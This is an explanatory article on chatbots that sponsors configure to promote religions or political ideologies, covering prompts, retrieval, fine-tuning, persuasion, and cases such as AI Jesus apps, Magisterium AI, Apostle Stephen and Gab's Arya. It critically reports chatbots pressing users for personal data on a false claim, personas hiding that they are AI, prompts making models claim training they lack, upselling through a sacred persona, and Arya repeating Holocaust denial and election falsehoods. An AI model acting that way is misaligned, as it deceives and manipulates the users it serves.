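# Chatbots Built to Promote Religions and Ideologies: Uses, Persuasive Power and Governance

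## What is a belief-promoting chatbot?

A belief-promoting chatbot is a conversational AI that a sponsor has configured to present or defend a religion or ideology, or to win people to it. The sponsor is whoever decides what the chatbot should promote, such as a church, a company, a political movement, a state or sometimes a lone enthusiast. Often the sponsor is not the company that made the underlying AI. People have brought religious questions to chatbots from the start. The religion scholar Margarita Guillory, interviewed by Barlow (2026) for *Should You Talk to God Using an App?*, says users of Eliza, a 1960s MIT program, typed "Are you God?" to it. Chatbots dedicated to a single faith came much later. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* describes a 20-year-old student in Kolkata who launched one for the Quran at the start of Ramadan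 in 2023 and woke seven hours later to find that heavy traffic had crashed it.

A conversation with such a system can be gentle. In ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat ‘Jesus AI’ Like the Real Jesus?*, Jessica Mouser, an editor at a Christian news site, describes her 24-minute video call with an AI Jesus from the company Just Like Me. She asked whether someone could learn about God by reading the Quran. The chatbot answered that the Quran would show her another perspective, and added, "I encourage also studying the Scriptures to grow in the Christian faith." When she asked how people receive eternal salvation, it cited the Gospel of John and then offered to pray with her. Just Like Me told ChurchLeaders that it hopes people will use the product for reflection, encouragement and guidance, and that it does not intend to replace faith, scripture or religious leaders.

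Most Christians would find nothing odd in those answers, but a Muslim teacher would have answered the question about the Quran very differently. Mouser could tell from the answers which way the chatbot leaned, but not what its makers had done to make it lean that way.

### Chatbots without a creed

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are meant for any task, not for promoting one creed. People ask them about religion far more often than they ask any dedicated product. OpenAI counts around 70 million religious enquiries to ChatGPT every week, 45 per cent of them about Islam and 34 per cent about Christianity, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. The developers of Ansari, an Islamic chatbot, report about 290 conversations a day in *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026). Enquiries and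 conversations are different units, but the gap is enormous either way. OpenAI says AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", while a sponsor with a creed wants roughly the opposite.

An assistant with no creed to promote can still encourage some religious conversions more than others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes a test in which commercial models received messages written as if from a sincere user thinking of moving from one religion to another, then the same messages with the two religions swapped. The models had no special instructions, user profile or chat history. They were repeatedly more positive about some moves than about the reverse. Conversion asymmetry here means a model's tendency to encourage joining a given religion more, or less, than leaving it. The paper stops short of calling this bias, because religions differ in how open they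 are to newcomers and how much they require of them. The asymmetry may be an accident of training in a general-purpose assistant, but it is intended in a chatbot built to win converts.

Users can also start spiritual conversations themselves. Language models were trained on a great deal of religious and philosophical writing, and the anthropologist Beth Singler points out in TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* that they can speak fluently in that style whenever a user leads them to it. One woman told Dazed that she uses ChatGPT to interpret the animals and symbols in her dreams. A researcher writing in Asia Times found numerous cases in which chatbots condoned or encouraged harm after long, life-altering conversations of this kind, though nobody keeps official statistics. These assistants fall outside the definition, however strong their effect, because nobody set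 them up to promote a faith.

A chatbot counts as belief-promoting if its sponsor set out to promote a belief, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Evangelicals Now's *Woman finds faith through Chat-GPT* reports that a young woman came to faith in Jesus after asking ChatGPT what different religions had to say about assurance. If the story is right, a general-purpose assistant played a part in a conversion, but it doesn't meet the definition because it had no sponsor trying to convert her.

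Scholars of religion use a related term, "godbot", for AI that offers religious or spiritual guidance. *God(bots) and Authority* (Davis, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these systems, including any app or website that generates new text and either belongs to a spiritual tradition or was trained on one of its texts. That rule applies regardless of the maker's aims and does not cover political ideologies.

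### How a sponsor shapes a model

A language model produces text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it learned from a vast body of writing. What it learned is stored in billions of numbers called weights. Training a good model from scratch is beyond the means of nearly every church or party, so sponsors usually start with an existing one. The cofounder of one Christian app told Christianity Today, in *Think of It As a Best Friend and Youth Pastor* (2026), that his company takes "off-the-shelf models from OpenAI, Google, etc." Ansari has run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in turn. The sponsor can then adapt the model in three ways.

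The cheapest way to make a chatbot promote a belief is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. One line may be enough to make a model adopt a creed. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, lists twenty such lines, with a blank for the religion. One directs the model to assume the beliefs of a given believer "without question". Several tell the model that it has had religious training, whether or not it has, so the chatbot may repeat a false claim when a user asks about its training. CBN's *What Would You Ask Jesus?* quotes an even shorter version that the developer of an app with biblical characters gave Religion News Service: "You are Jesus, or you are Moses, or whoever".

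Longer prompts resemble an editorial policy. Ansari's prompt places the assistant in the Sunni tradition, forbids it to attribute a ruling to a scholar without a reference, and tells it to present the main positions where schools of Islamic law disagree. Instructions like these measurably change behaviour. Kadous and colleagues report that adding a single page of instructions raised Ansari's score from +0.48 to +0.84 on a test of whether an assistant holds an appropriate stance under pressure (Kadous also co-wrote the test). Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tested 14 models on 120 scenarios of Christian guidance and found that structured instructions improved every model, by 3.96 points on average.

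A system prompt cannot guarantee a particular answer, because the model also responds to the rest of the conversation. An instruction's effect depends on the situation. Chao found that asking a model to compare perspectives helped with secondary doctrines but could be counterproductive on core doctrine or in a pastoral emergency. Users normally do not see the system prompt. The developers of Ansari and of ChristianGPT, a small Christian chatbot, publish theirs. ChristianGPT's instructions, in its *Data & Training Transparency*, include the heading "Evangelistic Intent". Even when a prompt is published, readers have to rely on the sponsor's word that the live system uses it.

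In retrieval, the sponsor chooses a collection of texts, software searches it for relevant passages, and the model answers from them. Ansari sends the model the user's question and descriptions of four search tools, which cover the Qur'an, the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and a collection of Qur'anic commentary. The model either answers or requests a search, which returns passages with their verse numbers or other references. The model reads these and either answers or searches again. After a maximum of ten searches, it must answer from what it has.

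This gives the sponsor control over the library but less control over how the model uses it, since the model decides whether to search at all, and about 65 per cent of Ansari's answers cite a primary source. Human raters found no invented material in Ansari's answers to 34 questions during Ramadan. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, so a system that fabricated in 8 per cent of its answers would still produce 34 clean ones about one time in seventeen. On a harder outside test of Islamic legal reasoning, with 718 questions, Ansari's hallucination rate (the rate at which it made things up) was 21.4 per cent, against 21.3 for GPT-5 and 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that retrieval does not eliminate fabrication, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval because Ansari ran on a different base model from the other two. Ansari challenged 96.1 per cent of questions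 built on a false premise, against 82.4 per cent for GPT-5.

Of the three methods, retrieval gives users the most to check. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* describes a demonstration in which the maker of a Catholic chatbot asked it a question about Islam, and the answer linked to six church documents. A reader can open all six but cannot see which documents the sponsor left out of the collection. A reference also doesn't prove that the chatbot looked anything up. The AI Jesus on Mouser's call cited "Matthew 29:12", but Matthew's Gospel ends at chapter 28.

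Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model most deeply. The sponsor trains the finished model on additional examples, which alters its weights, so the new tendencies persist without any instruction in the prompt. The cofounder who spoke to Christianity Today described fine-tuning on 30 versions of the Bible and some C. S. Lewis, followed by teachings particular to each denomination and then the values of individual partner churches. He was describing his own product and offered no measurements.

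Nobody can inspect a model's weights to see what the extra training did. The founder of the Apologist Project, a Texas nonprofit, told the Christian software developer Luke Plant that fine-tuning and retrieval would keep fabrications by the project's chatbot to a minimum. In *Should we use AI and LLMs for Christian Apologetics?*, Plant (2024) reports finding one after four questions. The chatbot misquoted the Greek of John 18:37, making Jesus declare that he is a king instead of saying "You say that I am a king". Models have improved a great deal since then, so the episode is poor evidence about today's error rates. But it is harder to dismiss Plant's broader point that no one knows how well extra training counters errors or biases in the original data. Kadous and colleagues similarly think their base model has a broadly Western moral outlook, which a sponsor's policy can soften but not replace.

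Users can learn about a chatbot's further training only from its maker's description, which is usually ambiguous. "Trained on scripture" may mean that the sponsor changed the model's weights, that the chatbot looks up verses, or that it is prompted to sound biblical. Every large model has already been trained on the Bible, so the phrase could describe any of them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and proselytism

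Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, values or does, whether by giving reasons or telling a moving story. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. A chatbot that lays out the case for an afterlife to a widow is persuading her, but if it picks the hour when she is most desperate and invents a message from her husband, it is manipulating her. Many real cases fall between the two, and where the moral line falls is a separate question.

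Proselytism means trying to convert someone to a religion they don't belong to. The word is often used disapprovingly, and many Christians call their own practice evangelism. They consider it an obligation, which Huizinga (2025), in *The Use of AI in Proclamation Evangelism*, traces to Jesus's command to make disciples of all nations. A belief-promoting chatbot doesn't have to proselytise. For example, it might urge lapsed Catholics, who already belong to the religion, to return to Mass.

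### How to read an effect size

Persuasion experiments report their results in units that are easy to confuse. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two equal groups. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for the existence of God, and the other talks with the same chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates how likely it is that God exists, from 0 to 100. The average rating is 55 in the first group and 50 in the gardening group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average, is 25 in both groups.

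Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The result can also be stated as shares of people instead of averages. If the ratings follow a bell curve, half of the gardening group and about 58 per cent of the other group will put God's existence above 50, a rise of 8 percentage points. It would also be true to call this a 16 per cent increase, as a press release might, because 58 is 16 per cent more than 50.

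Cohen's d depends on how much people differ to begin with. If the standard deviation had been 10, the same five-point shift would have given a d of 0.5. The same average could also mean that everyone shifted by five points, or that one person in ten shifted by fifty and the rest didn't change. This difference matters a good deal for religion, because joining a church is an all-or-nothing decision.

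### Four questions for sorting any system

The first question about a belief-promoting chatbot is who sponsors it, which its name and religious costume don't reveal. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* features a scholar who examined AI Jesuses and found that for-profit firms had made them and no church had endorsed them. The second question is whether the chatbot addresses members of the faith or movement, or outsiders. Some sponsors want to reach both. Christian Standard's *The Apologist Project*, a profile of a nonprofit, lists believers and seekers among the nonprofit's users and mentions a separate chatbot for ministry to Muslims.

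The third question is what the sponsor has told the chatbot to achieve. Explaining a doctrine, keeping a member faithful and winning a convert are different goals, even if the chatbot would say many of the same things for each. The last question is what the chatbot says it is. Davis and colleagues find that makers present their systems as assistants, as avatars of a religious figure, or as "angels" with access to higher knowledge, and sometimes as more than one of these. Chatbots also differ in how openly they say they are AI. The AI Jesus on Mouser's call described itself to ChurchLeaders as an "artificial companion" that can get things wrong. In another app, according to eNCA's *Virtual Jesus?*, the makers disclose that the characters are AI, but the Moses and Jesus characters do not acknowledge this when a user asks.

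Two imagined systems show how far apart the answers can be.

| Question | Parish study helper | "Maya" |
|---|---|---|
| Who sponsors it? | A Catholic diocese | A political movement, through a marketing firm |
| Whom does it address? | Parishioners | Undecided students who tap on an advertisement |
| What is it told to achieve? | Explain church teaching, link to the documents, send personal troubles to a priest | Sign students up as members |
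| What does it say it is? | An AI program that the diocese runs | A fellow student |

The diocese's helper and Maya are both belief-promoting chatbots. The helper does no proselytising as long as only parishioners use it. If the diocese put it on a public website with the same prompt, the second answer would change, and some of the helper's explanations would start to work as invitations. The trouble with Maya begins in the last row of the table. A student who believes she is chatting with another student has no reason to ask who the sponsor is or what it wants from her.

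## Which religious chatbots exist, and what are they built to do?

Most religious chatbots answer questions about a tradition from its own texts, speak as a sacred figure, or try to bring outsiders to a faith. Nobody has a full count. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan, academics at Coventry University, report in Asia Times that a quick search turned up more than a dozen Hindu chatbots alone. They add that most such systems have no official sanction and come from individuals or organisations that saw a demand. The anthropologist Beth Singler told the Associated Press that it is also unclear how much people use them (Local News Matters, 2026).

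### Reference tools

Magisterium AI is named after the Catholic term for the Church's teaching authority. Longbeard, a technology company founded by Matthew Harvey Sanders, built it after learning that Catholics were asking ChatGPT about doctrine. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops described an April 2024 demonstration in Rome, when the chatbot drew on more than 5,700 official documents and over 2,300 works of Catholic theology and philosophy. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported a library of 27,000 documents, and the app's listing now gives more than 28,000. Users get 90 free queries a week and need a Pro subscription for more.

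Sanders describes the goal as "radical fidelity to the magisterium of the church". He has also said Longbeard tried adapting commercial models and concluded that a serious Catholic AI had to be trained from scratch. But according to the app listing, the answers come from a "vector database", a store of passages that software can search by meaning, which suggests that the app uses retrieval. A library of 28,000 documents is enough for retrieval but far too small to teach a model to write fluent answers in more than 50 languages, so the model that writes them must have learned most of its language from other text.

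In August 2023 Father Philip Larrey, who chaired the product's advisory board, told Religion News Service that restricting the system to official Church documents "avoids the pitfalls of the use of AI". The following spring Catholic News Service raised a counterexample with Sanders. When asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, the chatbot had answered "no", although recent Vatican guidance let priests judge when a blessing might be appropriate. Sanders replied that the tool was useful in some cases and less so in others, and that people should talk to a human being if an answer seemed imperfect. One error from 2024 is weak evidence about the system today, but it points to a problem with any curated library, where a genuine document can be out of date. If the chatbot relied on older teaching here, its citations would still have looked sound.

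A reference tool can also serve evangelism. *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". Crux, the Catholic news site that ran the interview, discloses that Longbeard is a long-standing sponsor. Father Michael Baggot, a professor who converted to Catholicism about two decades ago, told the Rome forum that Magisterium AI gives people a safe place to explore questions they would not raise with friends or family, before they look for a person to talk to. Some users draw on it to persuade others. One reviewer on the app's page uses it to answer his non-Catholic wife's questions, and another wants to condense its answers for conversations with lapsed Catholics.

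Longbeard has several Catholic competitors. MagisAI, a free app launched by the Magis Center, answers from 20 books by the centre's founder, the Jesuit philosopher Robert Spitzer (Catholic News Agency, 2025). The brothers Peter and Thomas Cooney founded Acutis AI to answer from Catholic teaching instead of the ethical frameworks behind mainstream systems, according to Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future*. True Catholic AI runs Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, with what it calls a 2,700-line doctrinal charter. It offers five free questions a day without an account and 100 a day for $5 a month.

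Sanders scorns what he calls "AI wrappers", products that put a religious interface on an existing model without grounding it in religious texts. He has a commercial interest in that distinction, but the worry is reasonable, since an app can call itself Catholic when little besides its visual design is.

Orthodox churches have taken a more official approach. In October 2025, the Metropolis of Nea Ionia, a diocese in Athens, launched the chatbot LOGOS with a research laboratory, according to Orthodox Times' *Nea Ionia Metropolis takes a groundbreaking step* (2025). Bogdanovski's *AI Jesus?* calls it the first fully endorsed chatbot from a major Church institution. When a journalist asked LOGOS to introduce itself, it said it was based on Scripture, the Church Fathers (influential theologians of the early Church) and Orthodox tradition, and added, "I do not replace the spiritual father," according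 to RNN's *When the Church goes digital*.

The limit held in at least one test. The Greek Herald's *Church of Greece introduces LOGOS, its first AI platform* reports that LOGOS said it could not hear a confession and offered guidance and prayers for preparing one. Though cautious, the tool is still meant to bring the believer "to the next step, the Church", according to the diocese's bishop, Metropolitan Gabriel. The diocese particularly wants to reach younger people. Tumanko, the chatbot of the Tuman monastery in Serbia, provides only information about the church and its history.

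Reference tools exist for other religions too. The student in Kolkata launched QuranGPT for Ramadan in 2023. Asia Times lists both QuranGPT and a Jewish chatbot on the website of the organisation Aish that answers as Rabbi Nechemia Coopersmith. In Japan, Seiji Kumagai of Kyoto University thought AI and religion were incompatible until a monk challenged him in 2014 to help counter the decline of Buddhism. His team trained BuddhaBot only on early Buddhist scriptures, and a later version adds ChatGPT. The university provides it only on request, and one group in Bhutan has access.

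### Sacred personas

Text With Jesus, which Catloaf Software launched in 2023, lets users exchange messages with Jesus, Mary, apostles and prophets. Its founder, Stéphane Peter, says in Catloaf Software's *Text With Jesus launches voicemail-style audio responses from biblical figures* (2026) that he made it to give people a more approachable way to engage with Scripture. In June 2026 the app added spoken messages, which users can request from a character when they want the exchange to feel more personal or prayerful.

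The app's characters help to sell its premium version. Graham Martin, an atheist who hosts a podcast, told the Associated Press that the app gave him very good answers, but he was alarmed when its Jesus began encouraging him to upgrade. Martin grew up with American televangelists, who could ask viewers for money once a week, and he worries about people who form an emotional bond with a chatbot that they regard as their lord. Believers may find an upgrade prompt from Jesus harder to refuse than an ordinary one.

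Just Like Me charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with its AI Jesus, or $49.99 a month for 45 minutes ($1.11 a minute). At the per-minute rate, the 24-minute call that Jessica Mouser described for ChurchLeaders would cost about $48. The company's chief executive, Chris Breed, says he wants to bring young people a message of hope. He told the Associated Press that the company trained its model on the King James Bible and sermons, and modelled the face on Jonathan Roumie, who plays Jesus in the television series *The Chosen*. The company has not identified the preachers whose sermons it used.

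The avatar remembers earlier conversations. "You do feel a little accountable to the AI," Breed said, adding that users see it as a friend and have formed an attachment. Just Like Me sells minutes, so it earns more when users talk for longer, and attachment gives them a reason to do so. The company therefore has an incentive to prolong calls, though this doesn't prove that it designs its Jesus to do so. The incentive is weaker for a product like Magisterium AI, where subscribers pay the same however long a session lasts.

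Jesus Interactive announced the arrival of a newer video Jesus on Google Play on 2 November 2026. *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom* (Rabey, 2026) reports that the company built the face from images on the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that some Christians believe wrapped Jesus's body. The avatar speaks 94 languages with an Aramaic accent and answers from the 1611 King James Bible and biblical commentaries. Rabey notes that the King James translation carries no licensing fees, which may be part of its appeal to both companies.

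The president of Jesus Interactive, Alizabeth James, worked in entertainment and then real estate. She has no specialised theological training and says faith motivates her. She calls the avatar a "devotional interface" that points people to Scripture, prayer and the real Jesus, and says it makes no theological claim.

Many believers would dispute that, including some who build software. Cameron Pak, a Christian engineer, has written criteria for Christian apps and runs a website listing those he thinks meet them. An app must say clearly that it is AI and must not fabricate or misrepresent Scripture. Another of his rules is that "AI cannot pray for you, because the AI is not alive." Under that rule, the AI Jesus that offered to pray with Mouser would be a borderline case at best.

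Speaking as a god also affects how a chatbot presents scripture. In the Bhagavad Gita, the god Krishna urges the reluctant warrior Arjuna to do his duty in battle. Several Indian chatbots answer users in Krishna's voice, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC found that some consistently told users it was acceptable to kill someone if doing so was their dharma, or duty. Fenton and Shannahan also got answers that justified violence as duty when they tried Hindu chatbots. A commentary can explain that Arjuna's circumstances are particular and that Hindus have long argued over how literally to take the battle. A chatbot persona tends to leave out this context because its appeal is that Krishna speaks directly to the user.

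### Chatbots for outsiders

The Apologist Project is a Texas nonprofit that builds chatbots for evangelism and apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. Luke Plant caught it misquoting John's Gospel in 2024. Its founder, Jake Carlson, grew up in China as the child of missionaries and has more than 25 years' experience in software, according to Solas' *PEP Talk with Jake Carlson*. Besides a general chatbot, the project offers versions for people from Islamic or scientific backgrounds. The chatbot for Muslims won first place at one Christian hackathon and second in a challenge at another. It shows how a sponsor can adapt the same message to the objections a particular audience is likely to raise.

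Donations and volunteers support the project, and its chatbots answer from a collection of classical and contemporary Christian writing. It also supplies "white-label" chatbots, which other ministries can put their own names on and add to a website or messaging service. Christian Standard says these tools are meant to help ministries "prioritize serious seekers" and pass them to a person when they need a deeper conversation. This requires a person or program to judge from the conversation how interested each visitor is, so a visitor who asks about the Trinity may be assessed as a prospect without realizing it.

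Transform Iran, a Christian ministry to Iranians at home and abroad, made its chatbot Kairos for people who often cannot talk safely to a Christian. The ministry first intended Kairos to support the church in Iran and later opened it to seekers in general. Christian Today's *New AI tool makes it easier for Iranians to access the Gospel*, published in June 2026, reports that the tool is free and draws on a large body of Christian content, including 7,000 of the ministry's own Persian-language articles. Human moderators check its theology. Lana Silk, the ministry's chief executive, says the ministry designed every response to point people towards Jesus.

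The case for such a chatbot is strongest in a place like Iran, where converts from Islam face persecution, visiting a church can be dangerous, and people may only be able to discuss Christianity in private. But a log that identifies a user there could expose her to that danger, so it is far more sensitive than a record of someone in Ohio asking about Bible commentaries.

ExploreGod, an online ministry formerly known as Global Media Outreach, gives its chatbot, Gabe, a smaller role. Gabe directs visitors to a suitable resource or to one of the ministry's volunteers. In its announcement of the system, ExploreGod also described Co-Pilot, a tool due in mid-2025 that would find material and suggest replies while a volunteer chats with a seeker. Michelle Diedrich, an ExploreGod executive, says AI cuts the search for a good answer from minutes or even hours to seconds. If she is right, each volunteer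 can handle more conversations. Seekers would still be chatting with a person, though some of the wording may come from the software.

### One conversation, from question to handover

The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria in the 1950s and claims almost nine million members worldwide, runs a chatbot called Apostle Stephen on its website. In Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), Fenton describes an exchange with it that shows how a chatbot can move a visitor towards membership.

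Fenton began by asking about the church's congregations in Coventry. The chatbot, Apostle Stephen, replied that it needed his name, email address and phone number to help him. When Fenton said he would rather not share them, it told him the details were essential for giving him the best possible assistance. He asked for the information first, but the chatbot refused, and he said he would leave it for now.

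Apostle Stephen carried on anyway and set out seven steps to being "born again", which he had not asked about. They included acknowledging his sins, accepting Jesus, being baptised and joining a "Bible-believing church". The chatbot then led him in a "prayer for salvation", after which, it said, he had been born again. Finally, it asked once more for his name, email address and phone number, presumably so that people at the church could take over.

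A defender of the church could say that this order makes pastoral sense, because someone who has just prayed to become a Christian needs other Christians, and the church cannot introduce him to any without a way to reach him. Joining a church is also one of the steps on the chatbot's own list. This argument supports the request at the end much better than the one at the beginning. A church's address is public, and Apostle Stephen did not need a phone number to tell Fenton where to go on Sunday, so calling the details "essential" gave him a poor reason to hand them over.

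This was one conversation with one chatbot, and Fenton wonders whether it is unrepresentative. He and Shannahan found that less evangelical groups tend to run assistants that offer information when a visitor asks and make less effort to learn who the visitor is. The exchange also failed as recruitment, because Fenton never gave his details and nobody from the church could follow up. He was an academic trying out a chatbot, but a system that counted completed salvation prayers would have included his.

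### Withdrawals and refusals

Some builders have pulled back. In 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay organisation in California that explains and defends Catholicism, introduced an animated character called Father Justin. It chose a priest to make the answers "authoritative yet approachable", and said it was confident that users would not mistake the AI for a human. It also warned that the app was no substitute for talking to a priest.

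The character could nevertheless hear confessions and offer absolution, which in Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can give. Users also complained of unorthodox answers, including that parents could baptise a baby with Gatorade and that siblings could marry. Catholic Answers soon removed the priestly role, and Justin is now a lay theologian, still available at all hours. This change removed a false claim to authority but could not by itself make the answers more accurate.

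KhalsaGPT's makers, who are Sikhs, created it in 2023 as an experimental tool for people learning about Sikhism, whose authorities have banned AI depictions of the gurus and scriptures. A spokesperson told The Conversation that the makers had grown concerned about inaccurate or inappropriate answers on sensitive religious matters. They stopped active work on it and have sold no accounts or credits for about two years, although the website may still be online. They say they would resume work only after careful review and with guidance from recognised Sikh institutions.

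The company beingAI has spent years developing Emi Jido, an AI Buddhist priest that a Zen priest ordained in 2024. The company's founder, Jeanne Lim, hopes to offer the chatbot free to the public but has so far not released it, partly because of the ethical questions. She compares it to a child who needs to learn values before going out into the world.

Need Him Global, a Christian ministry whose volunteers talk to people online about faith, promises in *Artificial Intelligence in Evangelism and Faith* never to use AI to replace live conversations with people seeking faith. Staff, board members and volunteers must affirm this policy every year. The ministry does use AI to review conversations, improve its advertising and media, and simulate conversations for training new volunteers.

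Need Him Global's objection is partly theological, since it believes that automated conversation leaves out the power of the Holy Spirit. ExploreGod similarly believes that the Spirit lives in its volunteers and not in any technology, but it lets its chatbot, Gabe, greet visitors before a volunteer takes over. Need Him Global also objects on practical grounds to organisations that use chatbots to generate "salvations", arguing that "cornering digital visitors into making decisions does not lead to true transformation". This judgement comes from experience, and it would need follow-up data to confirm it, as would the enthusiasm of those who favour chatbots.

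### What the usage figures prove

Builders and news reports give several impressive numbers, which count quite different things.

| Chatbot | Published figure | Date | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magisterium AI | Over 180,000 people | Within a year or so of its July 2023 launch | How many came back after trying it |
| Magisterium AI | Up to 100,000 monthly users | July 2025 | What an ordinary month looks like |
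| Tumanko | Over 800,000 interactions in 24 hours | September 2025 | How many people were involved |
| Justin | "Tens of thousands" of questions a day | June 2026 | How many askers are Catholic already |
| Kairos | Access in 27 of the 30 "most persecuted" countries | June 2026 | How many people in each country |

The drop between the two figures for Magisterium AI probably doesn't reflect a decline in use. The 180,000 that Sanders reported in The Christian Post's *Catholic AI chatbot seeks to ensure fidelity to Church teaching* may well include everyone who had ever tried the service, whereas the later figure covers a single month. Neither figure shows whether use is growing. Tumanko's total could mean 800,000 people who each typed one message or 40,000 who each typed twenty. That chatbot was a novelty that crashed its own servers, so its first-day use is a poor guide to the following month.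 Kairos's claim would be true even if it had only one visitor in each country.

All of these apps are small compared with ChatGPT, which gets 70 million religious questions a week. Rabey reports that 22 million of those are about how to interpret religious texts. If each of Magisterium AI's 100,000 monthly users used the full free allowance of 90 queries a week, the total would be 9 million, or about an eighth of ChatGPT's religious traffic. Paying subscribers can ask more, but most users surely ask far less. For now, anyone worried about the religious influence of chatbots has at least as much reason to look at ChatGPT as at the apps built for religion.

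Even heavy use would not show that a chatbot wins converts. Many people who use reference tools and sacred personas already believe, and asking about the rules for fasting does not indicate a change of religion. Even when a chatbot is aimed at outsiders, fewer people remain at each step between saying a prayer and attending church regularly. A hypothetical chatbot might log 10,000 salvation prayers in a year, after which 1,000 people leave contact details, 200 visit a church and 50 are still attending a year later. The sponsor could truthfully publish any of these numbers, and the first would look best to donors. Some of the 50 might also have found a church without the chatbot.

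No published figures for these systems show how many people joined a congregation or were still there a year later. The evidence for conversion consists of individual stories, such as that of the young woman who came to faith after asking ChatGPT about assurance. Father Baggot's own history makes such stories believable, since he says online resources were instrumental in leading him to baptism some 20 years ago, long before Magisterium AI existed. Individual stories can't show how often this happens or how many people a pushy chatbot puts off. Sponsors that hand visitors over to people are best placed to find out, because a volunteer or a local pastor can see who turns up and who stays.

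## Which chatbots promote political ideologies?

Political sponsors of chatbots include a far-right social network, a browser company, Donald Trump's media company and a Chinese regulator. They shape their chatbots with the same tools that churches use: system prompts, chosen libraries of texts and further training. Some have found their chatbots harder to control than they hoped. One conservative chatbot lasted a month, and two others gave mostly left-leaning answers when outsiders tested them.

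### Arya

Gab, which Andrew Torba founded in 2016, is a social network popular with conspiracy theorists, Christian nationalists and far-right extremists. In January 2024 it launched Gab AI, which soon offered 91 chatbot characters, including Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. According to Gilbert's WIRED report *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, Gab told the default character, Arya, that it believed the Holocaust narrative was "exaggerated", climate change was "a scam" and the 2020 US election was rigged. Gab also told Arya to oppose vaccines, to say "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants", and to treat as valid the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace white populations with immigrants.

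Some of this is wording that many conservatives would share, but much of it is false. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, and Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election. When WIRED asked who had won that election, Arya followed its instructions and said that Trump had.

Torba presented Gab AI as an answer to bias. In January 2023 he wrote that every language model he had worked with had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024, *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). A year later he argued, without the antisemitism, that every chatbot carries its creators' bias and that most of those creators are on the left. He told WIRED that his own platform was "unbiased and uncensored" because it allowed various views. Gab did let users build characters with any worldview, and it offered a Joe Biden and a "Far-Left Helen" that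 called Gab extremist. But offering a range of characters doesn't make any one of them unbiased, and by Torba's own argument Arya carries his bias.

Torba also told WIRED that the platform was gaining 100,000 users a week. When asked for evidence, he cited only his position as CEO.

Better figures exist for Arya's spread on X. From 12 July 2025, anyone on X could tag the Gab AI account in a post and get a reply. *Gab AI*, an analysis by the Foundation to Combat Antisemitism (FCAS), counted more than 92,000 such posts, over 56,000 replies and 9 million impressions within a few weeks. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so the last figure does not show how many people read or believed the replies. About a quarter of the account's posts concerned antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel. That share includes posts on these topics whatever view they took, but the foundation's examples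 include replies that disputed the Holocaust's death toll. Gab AI was used far less than Grok, the chatbot built into X, which users had tagged in more than 44 million posts since March.

People who visit Gab's website generally know what kind of site it is, but someone reading the replies to a news story on X may see an answer from Gab's chatbot, Arya, without having heard of Gab.

Torba boasted in an email to users that Arya was the only model to test consistently on the political right. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in autumn 2025, asking each question three times. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya fell in the most right-wing category of one quiz and was the most conservative model on the other. Arya rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But it gave inconsistent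 answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions, and sometimes gave garbled replies such as "agreeStrongly".

A later test found almost the opposite. Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen policy questions to six models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Gab's Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones, although Gab still described it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles".

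The difference may come from how the testers accessed the model. Brookings used the paid version of Arya and made it pick from fixed options. Schaul used an API and supplied his own short system prompt. If his prompt replaced Gab's, he was testing something closer to the underlying model, and much of Arya's conservatism came from Gab's instructions. Brookings credits fine-tuning, but quiz results are not enough to determine which is responsible. Gab, which did not answer the Post's questions, may also have changed the model between the tests.

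### GIPPR and Truth Search

The makers of the TUSK web browser launched the chatbot GIPPR in 2023 and named it after Ronald Reagan's nickname, "the Gipper". It ran on OpenAI's technology, and TUSK said openly that the chatbot promoted conservative values, according to Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan*. Charisma News, a Christian outlet, called GIPPR centre-right, not far-right. Its article welcomed the chatbot partly on religious grounds, citing Jesus's call to be "the salt of the earth" as a reason for Christians to take part in technology.

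A month later TUSK shut GIPPR down and blamed OpenAI, which it said had found the chatbot in breach of its rules on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". OpenAI did not immediately comment for Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, so this is only TUSK's account. If it is accurate, the charge of deception is odd, because GIPPR advertised its politics. TUSK's chief executive, Jeff Bermant, made those politics less clear by also calling GIPPR the only chatbot that was "fair and balanced". GIPPR does not appear to have returned.

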